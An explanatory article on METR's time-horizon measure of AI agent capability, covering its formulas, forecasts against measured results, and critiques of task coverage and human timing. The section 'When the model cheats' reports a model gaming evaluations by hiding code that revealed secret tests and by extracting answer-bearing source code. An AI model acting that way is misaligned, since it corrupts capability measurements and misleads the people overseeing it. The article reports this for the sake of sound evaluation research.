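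Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The second form shows that the odds of success are even when *t* equals *h*. Setting the odds to 4 to 1 gives the 80% horizon:

$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose an invented model makes ten attempts at each of five task lengths.

| Task length (minutes) | Successes out of 10 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
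|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 88% |
| 16 | 7 | 73% |
| 64 | 5 | 50% |
| 256 | 3 | 27% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 12% |

The curve that makes these results most probable has *h* = 64 minutes and β = 0.73. The 50% horizon is therefore 64 minutes, and the 80% horizon is 64 × (1/4)^(1/0.73), or 9.6 minutes. The formula also gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, which means very little because it is far shorter than any task in the data. For this reason, METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

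### Why forecasters use it

A time horizon has a familiar unit and no fixed upper limit, since someone can always write a longer task. Its record also goes back to 2019. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 that year to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, and the logarithm of the horizon rose in nearly a straight line. The doubling time was 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240). No ordinary benchmark could have compared those two models, because any test that GPT-2 could partly pass would have been trivial for o3.

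METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives another reason for measuring length. AI agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a task but struggled to carry out many steps in sequence. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The project's scenario *AI 2027* relied on this kind of extrapolation.

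The steady trend also makes forecasts less sensitive to errors in the human times. If every task really took people a tenth of the recorded time, every horizon would be ten times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. Any threshold would then arrive 3.3 doublings later than predicted, or just under two years at seven months per doubling.

### Did the seven-month trend hold?

METR's first estimate of the doubling time, published in March 2025, was 212 days, or about seven months. A simple test of this estimate is to start from the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, and double it every 212 days. The table compares this projection with the values METR published in January 2026, before it corrected a mistake in its calculations. METR (2026) had by then expanded its task set from 170 tasks (version 1.0) to 228 (version 1.1), so the projection starts from 56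 minutes for version 1.0 and 60 minutes for version 1.1. All figures are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Projected, 1.0 | Measured, 1.0 | Projected, 1.1 | Measured, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 66 | 94 (48–165) | 71 | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 96 | 138 (68–281) | 103 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 137 | 289 (110–1,268) | 146 | 320 (170–729) |

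The projection was too low every time, and by November the measured horizon was more than twice the projected one. The projections fall inside the intervals on version 1.0 but all fall just below them on version 1.1, so whether the forecast clearly failed depends partly on the version used. Costa's comparison of the two versions also found that horizons grow faster on version 1.1. METR puts the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days on version 1.0 and 131 days on version 1.1. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

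In March 2026 METR corrected the mistake, which had made all its fitted curves slightly too flat. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on version 1.0 fell from 56 minutes to about 55, the corrected value cited in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), so the projection from 60 minutes is still a reasonable guide. It gives 3.1 hours for February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, but METR's corrected measurement for that model was 11 hours 59 minutes. For 8 May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, the projection gives only 4.2 hours.

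METR had also reported in 2025 that the doubling time might have fallen to about four months in 2024. A projection at that rate would have given 7.1 hours for Opus 4.6 and 12 hours for 8 May, which are still too low but much closer. Projecting from a single model is also a harsh test, because the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from 32 to 106 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues' longer-range forecast put the horizon past one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Reaching 167 hours from Opus 4.6's horizon requires 3.8 more doublings. These would take until about April 2028 at seven months per doubling, slightly before the start of the range, or until May 2027 at four months per doubling. The original range now looks too late, although nobody can yet measure a horizon of 167 hours.

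### Two forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. (Her ECI forecast was 169.) The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and she calculated that the long-run trend would lead to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher because recent progress might have been faster than that trend. By 5 March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

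The evidence was weaker than the headline figure suggests. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains Cotra's entire range, and she herself didn't take the 12 hours literally. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the test can't distinguish a result of 24 hours from one of 40. The forecast does well if it is scored with a cap at 16 hours, as with other saturated benchmarks, because she gave nearly an 80% chance to a result that high. However, a capped score can't show whether her median was too low.

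LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, forecast that the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes in May. The gap is 0.13 of a doubling, or about two weeks of progress at four months per doubling. The forecast was very probably too low, unless progress almost stopped for the rest of the year.

An 80% horizon of three hours lies well within the range of METR's tasks, but it still depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its S-curve raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, far more than the 9% difference between the May result and LEAP's forecast.

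### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take 8 hours or more, 5 take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. A few tasks can therefore have a large effect on the best models' results. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%.

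The drop came almost entirely from the RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the earlier version, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Most were cybersecurity competitions and machine-learning problems, which developers were already training their models to do. That training could raise scores on METR's test even if developers weren't targeting it, and the horizon could then grow faster than ability on other software work.

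Another critic argues in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that the intervals are too wide to separate models that are obviously different. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap a lot, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better. METR replies that the errors are correlated across models. If the tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, so the comparison between two models is more precise than their separate intervals suggest. METR accepts that individual horizons are imprecise. METR (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, gives Opus 4.5's original interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the researcher who wrote it had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

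### How long the tasks really take people

When METR released version 1.1, it had actual human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about 29% of all 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a usable human time. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length, and that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of 3.

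These errors tend to inflate the measured horizons. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, so a model that completes them gets too much credit. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more random errors to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to a dataset without errors. The results suggest that without these errors Opus 4.6's 50% horizon might be 25 to 40% shorter, though METR warns that this is very uncertain. In a simpler check, METR treated every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

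The length of a task also depends on who does it. In an experiment on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to work that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours and that an experienced team member might finish in minutes.

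Nevertheless, METR stands by the long-run trend. The task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grew with task length would have a limited effect on the doubling time. METR is less confident about the acceleration in 2025. It estimated the lengths of most of the long tasks instead of timing people on them, and if those estimates were systematically too high, part of the acceleration might not be real.

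### The gap between 50% and 80%

In Kwa and colleagues' data, models' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, but both doubled at almost the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates from this that models take about 14 months, or two doublings, to go from 50% to 80% reliability on tasks of a given length.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider for Opus 4.6. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. This is partly because the model occasionally fails very easy tasks. The S-curve predicts almost certain success on these, so a few failures flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one, and there are too few very long tasks to correct the overestimate at 50%.

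When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. A developer could therefore lower a model's 50% horizon by fixing its careless mistakes on short tasks, which would make a forecast of a longer horizon less accurate even though the model had improved.

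A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon on version 1.0 was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The kind of task is therefore often more useful to know than its length.

### Does each doubling mean the same amount of progress?

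METR's formula assumes that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is as large a step for AI as going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, since both multiply the length by ten. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data, using 26 models and all 228 tasks. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI from the models' successes and failures, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to the time humans take.

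The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range took people very different lengths of time but were about equally hard for AI, so a small gain in ability could let a model complete much longer tasks within the range. Outside it, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. Their method also predicted success on withheld tasks better than their baseline, a variant of METR's method, on all twelve measures they tried.

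This affects how to judge a forecast. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicted in 2023 that the horizon would grow from 4 minutes to 15 minutes. Growth from 4 hours to 15 hours is the same number of doublings, nearly two, but would require a much larger gain in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise in the horizon. When they plotted their estimates of the models' abilities without converting them into minutes, the points almost matched METR's original chart. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of software ability even where the conversion into human time is wrong. But nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond 30 hours. If it is flat there too, the horizon could jump from days to months after a modest improvement.

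### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, using less detailed data. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a one-hour horizon in software might manage only a minute or so of such work.

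The speed of progress can also differ. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning and finds a doubling time of 373 days, about twice METR's figure of 182. The two studies used different tasks, so the lack of written reasoning may not explain the whole gap. In some areas, task length hardly predicts success. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and whether its models could do them, although a higher price should usually mean more hours of work. METR's researcher says he still doesn't know why.

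OpenAI's own research provides a comparison with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we place each group at its geometric midpoint and draw METR's curve through the two points, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. That is one doubling every five months, close to METR's recent trend, but 2.2 hours is far shorter than the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February. The 80% horizon on the same curves barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the data.

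Naam, a critic of these extrapolations, examines OpenAI's data in more detail in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reports that at 80% success the real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. He attributes the gap to benchmarks made of tidy tasks that a program can grade. METR largely agrees about the tasks and has never claimed that an eight-hour horizon means AI can do a professional's daily work. But many forecasters have used the horizon to predict when AI will automate research, and for that purpose the difference between 12 hours and 2 is crucial. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

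### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted the source code containing the expected answer.

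The estimated 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when runs in which the model cheated were counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. A model probably cheats most on tasks it can't solve honestly, so leaving those runs out makes it look more capable.

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest. That is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, which is a larger difference than any plausible error in forecasting the trend would make. The two higher figures are also well beyond the length of METR's longest task, so they depend on extending the curve beyond the data. A forecast of the next record therefore needs to specify how cheating is treated, as well as the version of the test and the success rate.

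### Replacing the test

METR said in its February 2026 progress report that even the expanded test was "now nearly saturated". For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five separate tasks instead. One was a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested how well Claude judged conceptual arguments.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original test. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,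 its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The longer tasks make it easier to measure the strongest models, but METR would have to link the new scale to the old one before anyone could use the results to grade earlier forecasts. Cotra and LEAP made their predictions before METR released these tasks, and Cotra made hers when version 1.0 was still the current test.
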